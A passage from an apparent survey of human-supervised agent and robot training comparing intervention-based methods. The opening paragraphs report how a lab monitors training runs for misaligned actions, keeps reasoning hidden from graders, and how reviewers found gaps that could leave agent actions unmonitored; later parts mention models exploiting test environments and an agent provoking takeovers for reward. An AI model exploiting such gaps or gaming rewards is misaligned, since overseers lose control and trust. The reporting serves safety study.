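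In between, automated monitors watch the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which a live monitor looks for misaligned actions and is tuned to miss as few as possible, as Saunders and colleagues tuned their Blocker. A serious alert notifies someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run, so stopping it doesn't depend on that person's reaction time. People also check the training data by hand, with help from AI agents.

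The guidelines also address the danger of training an agent to avoid detection. They recommend penalizing models that try to exploit their test environment, but hiding the models' step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards. If the graders saw it, a model could get higher rewards by leaving its intentions out of its reasoning, and monitors that read the reasoning would lose their best evidence.

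Since no monitor catches everything, OpenAI also tries to limit what a missed action can do. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training models in isolated computer systems without live internet access, and reviewing their safety before they are used more widely. In Road Runner, the Blocker was the only protection, so each action it missed could lose the agent a life. With a second barrier in place, a missed action may do no harm.

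Outsiders can't easily judge how well these layers work. OpenAI had teams of its own agents test the new defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. It reported no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

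## How much human attention does training take, and who decides when it is needed?

Papers usually measure human effort by counting the steps a person controls, but people spend time on training in other ways too. An operator training a robot to pack boxes, for example, spends some of her time guiding its arm and some watching in case something goes wrong. If the robot can call her, she doesn't have to watch, but she has to stay close enough to respond. Each call interrupts her other work, and she has to walk over and find out what happened before she can help. Controlling the robot, watching it, being on call and switching tasks are separate demands on her attention, and a method that reduces one can increase another.

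Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, combine acting and switching in one formula for the burden on a supervisor:

$$B = L\,C + D$$

$D$ is the number of steps the person controls, $C$ is the number of switches between robot and human control in either direction, and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in steps. Ten takeovers of two steps each give a total $CL + D$ of $20L + 20$, while two takeovers of ten steps each give $4L + 20$. If a switch takes 30 steps, the totals are 620 and 140, although the person acts for 20 steps in both cases. The formula does not count time spent watching or on call.

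### Human-gated and agent-gated control

Human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger and PVP require the person to watch all the time. In agent-gated methods, the agent decides when to ask for help, so the person can do other work or supervise other robots. Language-model agents can ask in words, but a robot or a simulated car needs a numerical rule for when to ask. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the choice between these approaches as a trade-off between coverage, safety and expert effort. *BlenDAgger* (2026) avoids the choice by blending the person's corrections with the policy's actions, so control never passes completely from one to the other.

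An early agent-gated method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict whether the agent's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount. If the classifier predicts that it would, the person takes over. Because the same threshold starts and ends a takeover, control can switch repeatedly between the two. LazyDAgger returns control only when the difference falls below a stricter threshold, and it measures this difference from the person's actual actions instead of predicting it. In three simulated tasks with legged robots, where a program acted as the supervisor, LazyDAgger reduced switches by an average of 60%.

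### Disagreement among copies of the policy

Another approach is to train several copies of the policy on the same demonstrations and measure how much their proposed actions differ. The copies tend to agree in situations that resemble the demonstrations and to disagree elsewhere. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, call this disagreement "doubt". Their agent may act only if

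$$\lVert \bar a - a_h \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the copies' proposed actions, $a_h$ is the expert's action, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the proposals. The limits $\tau$ and $\chi$ are set in advance.

For example, on a familiar road, five copies of a driving policy propose steering angles of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The variance is 0.0002, below the threshold $\chi$ of 0.02, so the agent passes the test for doubt. At a strange junction, the copies propose −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0, which would steer the car straight ahead, but the variance is 0.1, above the threshold, so the expert takes over.

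Menda and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum. When the agent only had to match the expert, it could act in scattered, often dangerous situations where the two agreed by chance. The limit on the agent's doubt kept it close to situations it had data about. On a simulated running robot, this limit also produced better agents for the same loss of performance during training.

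The experts in these tests were programs. The full rule would save a human expert little effort because, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, the expert has to supply an action at every step. Later methods drop this comparison and use the agent's uncertainty as a signal to call someone.

### Novelty and risk under a budget

Some situations are familiar but still difficult. A robot that has to thread a ring over a cylinder reaches the tip of the cylinder in every successful demonstration, so copies of its policy may agree about what to do there. But a small error can wedge the ring against the side. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine disagreement among five copies, which they call novelty, with an estimate of risk:

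$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q_G(s,a)$$

$\hat Q_G$ estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $a$ and then continues on its own, with a tiny discount for delay. The robot calls for human help when novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

The person sets the thresholds by choosing a budget, such as 1% of steps. The method then places each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has visited lie above it. If the robot has visited 1,000 situations, the risk threshold falls just below the ten riskiest. The person keeps control until risk falls below its median and the robot's proposed action is close to the person's.

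In the main experiment, a person used a keyboard to supervise a simulated robot learning the ring task. Each method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps. The table, calculated from the published totals, divides those steps by what the supervisor had to do.

| Method | Takeovers | Steps acting | Steps watching | Steps on call | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
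| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 0 | 8,460 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 0 | 9,004 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 8,295 | 0 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 0 | 5,847 | 73% |

LazyDAgger's supervisor had to act the least and ThriftyDAgger's more than four times as much, but the two methods needed almost the same number of takeovers. HG-DAgger's supervisor acted less than half as much as ThriftyDAgger's, but also had to watch the robot for the rest of the run. ThriftyDAgger burdens a supervisor less than SafeDAgger only if switching to the robot and back takes longer than about ten steps.

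ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot calls a person to take over, but not how long each takeover lasts. Takeovers averaged 49 steps, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger, so with a budget of 1% the person still controlled the robot for 42% of the training.

These longer takeovers gave ThriftyDAgger more human actions to learn from, which may partly explain its higher success rate. The amount of data isn't the whole explanation, because a version without the novelty test used more human steps than HG-DAgger and succeeded only 49% of the time. But in a second task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52% of the time and HG-DAgger 56%.

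The advantage of agent-gated control was clearer when one person supervised several robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task for 350 steps per method. With the agent-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play. The table shows averages per participant.

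| Method | Rings placed | Takeovers | Seconds at the controls | Total seconds | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 533 | 793 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 448 | 613 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 415 | 610 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 365 | 626 | 33.0 |

With three robots, ThriftyDAgger required the least time at the controls, although it had required people to act the most with one robot. HG-DAgger occupied its supervisors for all 793 seconds, partly because the computer took longer to draw three robots at once. Participants found ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other two methods. They had trouble following three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting their game.

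A robot that called for help while the person was busy with another robot had to wait. Waiting does no harm when the robot is holding a ring, but a moving car can't stop and wait in the middle of a bend. The LazyDAgger paper explicitly assumes that the task can pause while control changes hands.

### Predicting when a person would step in

A person supervising a car takes over because of what the car is about to do, whether or not the road is familiar. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give an example in which the vehicle ahead suddenly turns right. The supervisor steps in, but disagreement among copies of the policy stays too low to trigger a request for help. On a curve the agent can already handle, the disagreement is high enough to trigger an unnecessary request.

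Their method, AIM, learns to predict takeovers instead. The supervisor first watches one or two whole drives and takes over when necessary. From the recorded actions, AIM learns a value $Q^I(s,a)$ that is high when the supervisor would probably step in. Training reduces the error

$$J^{AIM} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^I(s,a_h)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(a_r,a_h)\,(Q^I(s,a_r)-1)^2\big]$$

$a_h$ is the supervisor's recorded action, and $a_r$ is what the current policy would do in the same situation. The function $f$ is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$, and 0 otherwise. The supervisor's action has a target of −1, and the agent's action has a target of +1 only when $f$ is 1. These signs are the reverse of PVP's because a high value here means that the agent needs help.

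Suppose the supervisor steered 0.40 to the left to avoid a traffic cone, and the agent would have steered only 0.10. The squared difference is 0.09, so if $\epsilon$ is 0.02, training pushes the value of the agent's action towards +1. Once the agent has learned to steer 0.35 to the left, the squared difference is 0.0025, which is below $\epsilon$, so the +1 target disappears. The −1 target for the supervisor's very similar action remains, so the predicted need for help falls.

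AIM also uses PVP's reward-free update to carry these values back to earlier steps, so the agent can call for help before it makes a mistake. When Cai and colleagues removed this update, the success rate in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%.

The agent calls for human help when $Q^I$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$. To set $\beta$, AIM calculates $Q^I$ for the current policy's action in stored situations from the agent's own driving and takes the 95% quantile, so 50 out of 1,000 such situations would trigger a call. The threshold is relative, so some stored situations will be above it however well the agent drives. Calls can still become rarer, because a better agent stops getting into the worst situations from its early drives.

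Once in control, the supervisor drives until

$$\lVert a_r - a_h \rVert^2 \le \epsilon$$

After the first drives, AIM sets $\epsilon$ to the average squared difference between the agent's actions and the supervisor's. The agent therefore regains control when its proposed action is at least as close to the supervisor's as it was on average in those drives.

On a test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM called for human help only near these obstacles after 2,000 training steps and not at all after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger was still calling for help near them after 4,000 steps.

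### What the 2,000 steps leave out

Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of expert involvement in the MetaDrive simulator and then tested the agents on new roads. The expert reached its destination in 84% of drives.

| Method | Steps under expert control | All training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
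| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The 2,000 steps include all the time the expert spent watching for HG-DAgger and PVP, but only the steps under expert control for the agent-gated methods. This is reasonable if the expert can do something else between calls. But if the expert has to sit in the car and wait, AIM takes up 7,700 steps of their time, nearly four times as many as HG-DAgger, and HG-DAgger should have been allowed 7,700 steps too. AIM also had more than twice as many expert actions to imitate as HG-DAgger, and nearly five times as many as PVP.

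The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is more convincing because it counts the same kinds of human effort for both methods. AIM's success rate was 24 percentage points higher, with slightly less expert control and a shorter run, and the standard deviations over five runs were only 6 and 3 points. In a second task, finding a way through several rooms, AIM succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 20% for HG-DAgger. The results show that AIM has a better rule for when to call the expert than earlier agent-gated methods, but not that it takes less of a person's time than human-gated training.

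No person took part in any of these runs. The experts were trained neural networks, which respond instantly and don't get tired or distracted. HACO's car runs at about ten steps a second, so a person who needs two seconds to look up and take the wheel would miss about 20 steps.

A program's actions may also be much easier to imitate than a person's. HG-DAgger succeeded 61% of the time in this experiment after 2,000 steps, but only 4.5% of the time after 51,000 steps when Peng and colleagues ran it with people at a keyboard. The experiments may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about results with simulated supervisors.

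### When the agent fails to call

An agent that is confidently wrong does not call for help. Copies of a policy can all make the same mistake because they learn from the same demonstrations. If every demonstration passed through green traffic lights, all five copies might agree to drive through a red one. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that in familiar situations a limit on doubt allows any action, however far from what the expert would do. AIM can fail in a similar way, since it learns from situations the supervisor has already dealt with and has to guess about new kinds of mistakes.

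In the ring experiment, attempts during training failed more often without constant supervision. All 83 succeeded with HG-DAgger, when someone was always watching, compared with 76 of 86 with ThriftyDAgger and 37 of 67 with LazyDAgger. The difference was smaller when ThriftyDAgger trained a real surgical robot to route a cable around pegs. It succeeded in 19 of 21 attempts, compared with all 20 under HG-DAgger. Some of the failures may have been attempts that ran out of time. A jammed ring does little damage, but a car that fails to call for help may have a crash that a supervisor could have prevented.

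Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but also causes more unnecessary calls. Newer methods try to improve the signal itself. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of takeovers as a key factor in how useful the resulting data are, and uses the expert's feedback to adjust that timing. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model's estimate of task progress to decide when to call the person. Such a model could detect that a robot has stopped making progress even when its policy's confidence is high, though the model can also be wrong.

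### Replacing the supervisor

A robot that calls for help less often needs less watching, but someone still has to operate it when it calls. In *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an automated assistant does most of this operating. A person gives one demonstration to set up the assistant, then steps in only when the task is close to failing. Participants in user studies reported a lower workload.

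AutoSERL, the method of Liu et al., replaces HIL-SERL's human corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. At each step, it finds the nearest point within a section of the demonstrated path, and this section moves forward over time. If that point is ahead of the robot and more than 2 cm away, the system moves the robot to within 5 mm of the path. If the robot gets stuck near the target object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These interventions stop permanently once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten of them.

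Liu et al. tested AutoSERL on six tasks: inserting a plug and a USB connector, hanging up a clothes hanger, a spoon and a correction tape, and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each task. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes to reach the same level and was faster only with the USB connector. The AutoSERL robot also improved on the demonstration it was given, inserting the plug in 54 steps instead of 99.

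These tests used the same starting arrangement every time, which suits a method that relies on one recorded path. When *UniIntervene++* tested AutoSERL on its own five tasks, AutoSERL succeeded 74% of the time on average, and a person had to control the robot for 14% of training steps. In one attempt, the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL brought the arm back to the demonstrated path but never reopened the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring. Liu et al. acknowledge that a single demonstration can't cover many different kinds of failure.

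At each decision, the automated supervisor in UniIntervene++ can leave the learning policy in charge, steer the arm towards a successful demonstration, or run a task-specific program that moves and grips objects based on their estimated positions. The supervisor receives the task's reward minus a penalty for each use of help, so it learns to use help only when it is worthwhile. The system also regularly withholds automated help for a period to check whether the policy has improved, and lengthens these periods when the policy does well.

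The table shows the success rate after training, followed by the share of training steps under human control.

| Task | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer a ring | 83% / 39% | 53% / 17% | 88% / 0.3% |
| Insert a tube | 85% / 40% | 80% / 0.1% | 92% / 2.6% |
| Insert a USB connector | 90% / 52% | 88% / 3.9% | 97% / 1.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 85% / 63% | 80% / 17% | 87% / 0.01% |
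| Fold a towel | 75% / 77% | 67% / 34% | 85% / 0% |
| Average | 84% / 54% | 74% / 14% | 90% / 0.8% |

UniIntervene++ increased success only modestly over HIL-SERL, but it nearly eliminated human control. The robot still needed help from the two automated controllers, which operated it for more than half of all training steps. In the two tasks where the researchers tried training without the task-specific program, the robot never succeeded. Some of the human effort has therefore moved from correcting the robot to preparing a suitable program for each task, which the percentages in the table don't include.

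These figures don't include time on call either. Training on the ring task lasted 131 minutes, and 0.3% of that is about 24 seconds. But the job still took a person over two hours, because they had to be ready to take over for safety reasons, especially early on, when the untrained policy could get into dangerous positions.

AutoSERL also needs someone to give the demonstration, choose the recovery points on it, and label successful attempts by hand. Each attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, so the person labelling presumably has to watch. A trained detector like HIL-SERL's could take over the labelling, but in a task like towel folding, a person or another machine would still have to unfold the towel before each new attempt.

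## What happens when the human teacher is late, inconsistent or wrong?

Most methods that learn from takeovers assume a teacher who watches closely, steps in on time and acts well. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation of PVP, which needs an attentive person throughout training. Real supervisors react late, get tired and make mistakes, and an agent that copies everything they do learns those faults along with the task.

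### Takeovers that come late

In a simulator that runs at ten steps a second, a supervisor who needs half a second to react intervenes five steps after the mistake. If the agent is already correcting itself by then, HACO's cosine formula keeps the penalty small. Suppose the car has drifted towards the kerb and is steering back, 0.3 to the left with an acceleration of 0.4, when the supervisor takes over and steers 0.4 to the left with an acceleration of 0.3. The cosine of the angle between the two actions is 0.96, so the penalty is 0.04 instead of the full 1.

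This keeps the penalty off the correction but doesn't move it to the mistake. The action that caused the drift came five steps earlier and gets only a discounted share of the same 0.04. The formula also doesn't account for the size of an action, so an agent that brakes gently when the person brakes hard gets no penalty.

PVP does not account for delays in the human's response. After a late takeover, it can set targets of +1 and −1 for two nearly identical actions. In a slow grid game, Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the agent's next action on the screen before the game carried it out, but driving leaves no time for such a preview.

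The length of the delay also varies. COACH assumes a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, but *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that people step in once the agent's errors add up to a threshold, which is higher for a distracted person. Under this assumption, smaller errors go uncorrected for longer. If the threshold is 1, a person takes over after two steps when the error is 0.5 per step, but after twenty when it is 0.05.

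In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. They trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's actions and progress. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. But its recent progress, measured as the rise in estimated value over the last few steps, was lower before takeovers for all eight participants. People mostly stepped in after the robot had been stuck or moving further from success for a while. If so, the last action before a takeover, which RLIF gives a reward of −1, is often no worse than the actions before it.

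### Fatigue and inherited habits

Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from PVP's policy because their participants found it exhausting to supervise an agent whose actions kept changing erratically. But the same change cut HACO's success rate in the CARLA simulator from 40% to 20%, perhaps because HACO relies on random actions to explore.

These experiments can't show what happens to a supervisor over a working day. In both the HACO and PVP studies, a session lasted about an hour and the participant then rested for at least three hours. The evidence on stress comes from a questionnaire that five people filled in.

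Agents also inherit habits that made sense for the supervisor. HACO's supervisors braked to rescue the agent after it made a mistake, but the agent learned to brake even when it hadn't made one, so it drives slowly. Li and colleagues report that it also gives way often at junctions. Crash counts can hide this fault, since a slow car has more time to avoid a collision.

Li and colleagues leave the remedy to future work. One option is to learn from the person's decision to step in without copying what they did next, as RLIF does. Another is to reward speed directly, as HIL-SERL does by discounting later successes, though this requires a programmed or learned test of success.

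### How good are people's corrections?

The PVP paper promises that an appendix will show how poor human behaviour damages learning. The appendix has no experiment with poor demonstrators. It proves a limit, similar to HACO's, on how often things go wrong during training:

$$S_{\pi_b} \le \frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

$S_{\pi_b}$ is the expected discounted number of undesired actions under shared control. As before, $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are the chances that the person lets such an action through or takes one themselves. The new term, $\psi$, is the share of steps under human control. If $\kappa$ is 0.001, $\epsilon$ is 0.05, $\psi$ is 0.37 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the limit is (0.001 + 0.0185)/0.01 = 1.95. If the person controls a tenth of the steps, the limit drops to 0.6.

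The proof works only if $\epsilon$ is the person's error rate during takeovers, but the appendix defines it as an average over all situations. The two can differ a lot because people take over at the hardest moments. The formula also doesn't cover what the agent learns from the person's errors.

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the quality of corrections by dividing the number of steps the robot would need to finish the task after each action by the number it would need after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Actions in human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and actions during takeovers averaged 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, but PVP would have set a target of +1 for all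 of them.

These scores may be too harsh, since they come from a trained network rather than from the true best action. If the reference policy grasps an object from the left, a person who reaches for the right side may get a poor score for a good plan. A single small movement also rarely triples the time a task needs, so errors in the value estimates have probably inflated the 3.16.

To find out how much bad corrections matter, the researchers replaced the person with programs at four skill levels. When the program always succeeded at the task, most methods learned quickly, including HG-DAgger, which only imitates the teacher. With weaker programs, the weakest of which succeeded 42% to 58% of the time, the researchers' own method, Q-OIL, kept its lead.

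### Deciding how far to trust a takeover

Q-OIL treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Like HIL-SERL, it also uses a reward for completing the task. It learns two estimates of action value, with these targets:

$$Q_{task}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{task}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{opt}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,I + \gamma\, Q_{task}(s',a')$$

$I$ is 1 on steps under human control and 0 otherwise, $b$ is a small bonus, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take next. The policy is trained to choose actions with a high $Q_{opt}$ and, through a second, weaker term, to imitate the person.

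Both targets use $Q_{task}$ to estimate future value, so the bonus raises the value of the person's action but not of the robot's earlier actions that led to the takeover. With a single estimate, the bonuses would add up. If $b$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a takeover of 20 steps could add 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + ... + 0.99¹⁹) = 1.82, which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The robot would then learn to provoke takeovers, as HACO's agent did without its penalty for them. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single estimate, its success rate fell as the bonus grew.

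Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself as takeovers become rarer, because training samples evenly from all past steps. But it fades slowly: if a person controls 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, a fifth of the stored steps still carry the bonus at the end. The runs with a single real robot arm lasted at most 10,000 steps.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot, and compared it with the same kind of training without the bonus. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, and without the bonus it never did. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 without the bonus. The person also controlled a smaller share of the training steps with Q-OIL, 18% instead of 25% for the bottle and 11% instead of 24% for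 the beans. The bottle result is convincing as a comparison of two trained policies, but the bean result isn't, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time.

*ROVE* (2026) deals with a fault that is particularly common with humanoid robots. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it, and an operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment copies its pose as closely as possible before taking over. Even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the robot's hand back while they get used to its position. ROVE therefore divides each recording into the robot's own actions, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery that follows, and uses this reward:

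$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when the task succeeds} \\ -500 & \text{when the robot fails on its own} \\ -500 & \text{at the end of the adaptation} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

If the recovery takes 100 steps, situations during it have a value of −100 or higher, while situations before it have a value of about −600. The operator's hesitation therefore gets the same low value as the robot's failure, and only the recovery counts as a good example.

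Recordings that pass through similar situations can end very differently, so ROVE also gives more weight to the better outcomes. It trains the value estimate $V(s)$ towards a target $\hat V$, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the estimated value of the situation they lead to. The error is

$$\big|\,\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V(s)\}\,\big|\,\big(\hat V - V(s)\big)^2$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V(s)\}$ is 1 if the outcome was worse than estimated and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the recordings from a situation have a target of −100 and the other half have a target of −600. With $\tau = 0.5$, the estimate settles at their average, −350. Raising $\tau$ to 0.9 makes better-than-expected outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, so the estimate settles at −150. This reflects what a competent recovery can achieve, but it will be too high if the good outcomes were due to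 luck.

ROVE uses these values to label each short sequence of actions as good or bad, and trains the policy with the label as an extra input. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. Each round also added new data, so the method explains only part of the rise. The comparison with HG-DAgger is better evidence of the method's effect, because imitating the operators' actions made the robot hesitant and less successful than it was before the takeovers.

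Two other methods address the same problem. *GAINS* (2026) learns the range of outcomes that may follow an action and chooses actions based on the worse outcomes in that range, whereas ROVE is optimistic. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) presents SiLRI, which combines reinforcement learning and imitation with an adjustable constraint (a Lagrange term), and tests it on eight real robot tasks.

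### Two success rates for one method

HACO's results show how hard it is to separate a method from the people who supervise it. Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 83% in the MetaDrive simulator. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO again for the PVP paper, its success rate was 14% with a keyboard, one of three devices they tried.

| Paper | Device | Training steps | Steps under human control | HACO's success | PVP's success |
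|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Steering wheel | 30,000 | 8,300 | 83% | not tested |
| PVP | Steering wheel | 40,000 | 21,200 | 36% | 81% |
| PVP | Keyboard | 40,000 | 19,200 | 14% | 86% |
| PVP | Gamepad | 40,000 | 28,400 | 0% | 92% |

The control device seems to matter. Peng and colleagues noticed that people push a gamepad's stick all the way, while a keyboard changes the steering in small increments. HACO sets no upper limit on its values, so they think it learns these extreme actions too strongly. But the device can't explain the whole gap, because with a steering wheel the second HACO result was still 47 percentage points below the first. Lack of training can't explain it either, since the later runs were longer.

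The software settings also differed. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 steps, while Peng and colleagues used batches of 128, a learning rate three times as high, and a value of 1 instead of 10 for one parameter of the value update. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause, because all three HACO researchers also worked on PVP.

The human supervision also differed between the two studies. One person supervised each run in the HACO paper. The PVP study had five participants, all students aged 20 to 30 with a driving licence, who were advised to do all the driving for the first one or two episodes. HACO is sensitive to how people take over. When Li and colleagues tested longer, less frequent takeovers, its success rate fell to 40%, close to the 36% in the PVP study. The PVP participants did control the car for about half of all steps, compared with 28% in the HACO paper,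 but they may have had to because the agent was learning badly.

Neither figure is enough to establish how well HACO works. The 83% is an average over three runs, and its standard deviation of 4 points measures only the variation between those runs, not how the method would do with other supervisors. Peng and colleagues report no spread for the later figures, so these apparently come from one run per device. A single unlucky run or unsuitable supervisor could therefore account for much of the difference. To find the cause, several people would each have to train several agents with both sets of software settings.

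Small studies can detect an effect more easily when it appears in everyone. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the robot's progress had slowed before takeovers for all eight participants. If this were true of fewer than about 69% of such people, the chance of finding it in all eight would be below 5%. The conclusion applies only to people like the participants, who were all familiar with operating robots remotely.

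### Can teachers tell whether their feedback helped?

A teacher who notices that an agent has got worse could undo the last update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people notice. In their online study, 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. The participants knew how many points everything was worth. After each of five rounds, a program switched the agent to whichever policy in a ready-made set agreed best with the participant's corrections so far.

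One group always received the new policy. This policy was better than the old one 74% of the time on the board the participant had just corrected, but only 65% of the time on average over 18 boards. The other groups watched both policies play and chose which to keep. Some watched them on the board they had corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

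When the new policy was worse overall, participants who saw the corrected board chose correctly 42% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Those who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 73% of the time. Yet the first group rated their demonstrations higher for showing how the feedback had changed the agent. People's satisfaction with a comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them choose correctly.

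The better comparison will be hard to reproduce in practice. The program needed each policy's true score to find the board with the biggest difference, and designers often turn to human feedback because they have no such score. They could instead look for situations where the two policies act differently, which doesn't require a score. The study also swapped complete policies in and out, so it doesn't show whether people notice an agent that gets worse gradually.

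### What simulated humans leave out

Human studies stay small because every run takes up someone's time. A simulated teacher can supervise as many runs as computing time allows, and researchers can vary one of its faults while holding the others constant. The RLIF experiments did this by pairing good timing with poor skill at the task. But a simulated teacher has only the faults its designer thought of.

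Teegavarapu and colleagues built a more realistic simulated supervisor from their recordings. It tracks the robot's recent progress, $G$, which is the rise in the reference policy's value estimate over the last $k$ steps. Its probability of stepping in is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{when } G < \delta \\ \beta & \text{when } G \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the least progress it expects and $\alpha$ is the higher of the two probabilities. On recordings that the researchers had set aside for testing, this rule identified 61% of real takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule like RLIF's that judges single actions. Both rules gave many false alarms. Only 17.5% of the moments that the progress rule picked out were real takeovers, and 11% for the other rule.

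The choice of rule affected which learning method looked best. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs, and the progress rule produced the same ranking of methods as these runs. This is encouraging, but it is only one ranking, and two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL. The rule that judges single actions favoured HG-DAgger, while takeovers at random moments improved the results of HIL-SERL. A paper that tests its method with only one simulated supervisor may therefore report a ranking that real people would not reproduce.

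Even this supervisor lacks most of the faults described above. It doesn't get tired, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same however long it has been watching. Its corrections come from a partly trained robot policy that succeeds 50% to 70% of the time, so it makes a neural network's mistakes and not those of an operator who is still getting used to the robot's pose. It also never takes over for as long as people sometimes do, because the researchers excluded the longest quarter of the recorded takeovers. Simulated judges have similar gaps. They usually apply a fixed standard, unlike the people who trained COACH's virtual dog. (Simulated users of language models have to imitate conversation as well.)

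A progress rule also needs a value estimate from a policy that can already do the task. Researchers can use the rule to compare methods on tasks they have solved, but for a new task they would still need a person.

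## How does an agent learn to work with a person as a partner?

An agent that learns from takeovers is meant to do the task alone eventually, but an agent that learns as a partner will always share the task with a person, so how well its policy works depends on how that person behaves. For example, a car that always goes first at a one-lane bridge works well with a driver who always waits, but crashes with a driver who also goes first.

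### Why practice with copies is not enough

Agents reached expert level in competitive games such as Go through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works less well for cooperation. An agent that expects perfect play benefits when a human opponent makes a mistake, but does worse than it expected when a human partner makes one. Suppose an agent in a competitive game picks a move that guarantees it 3 points against the best reply. If a human opponent blunders, the agent may get 7. In a cooperative game, where both players receive the same score, the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner replies perfectly. If a human partner slips, both may get 1.

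Self-play also produces arbitrary conventions. Two people who meet in a corridor can both step left or both step right, and either choice works if they match. Copies of one agent always match, so the agent never learns what to do with someone who steps the other way. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have guessed.

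### The Overcooked experiments

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, a counter separates them so that neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

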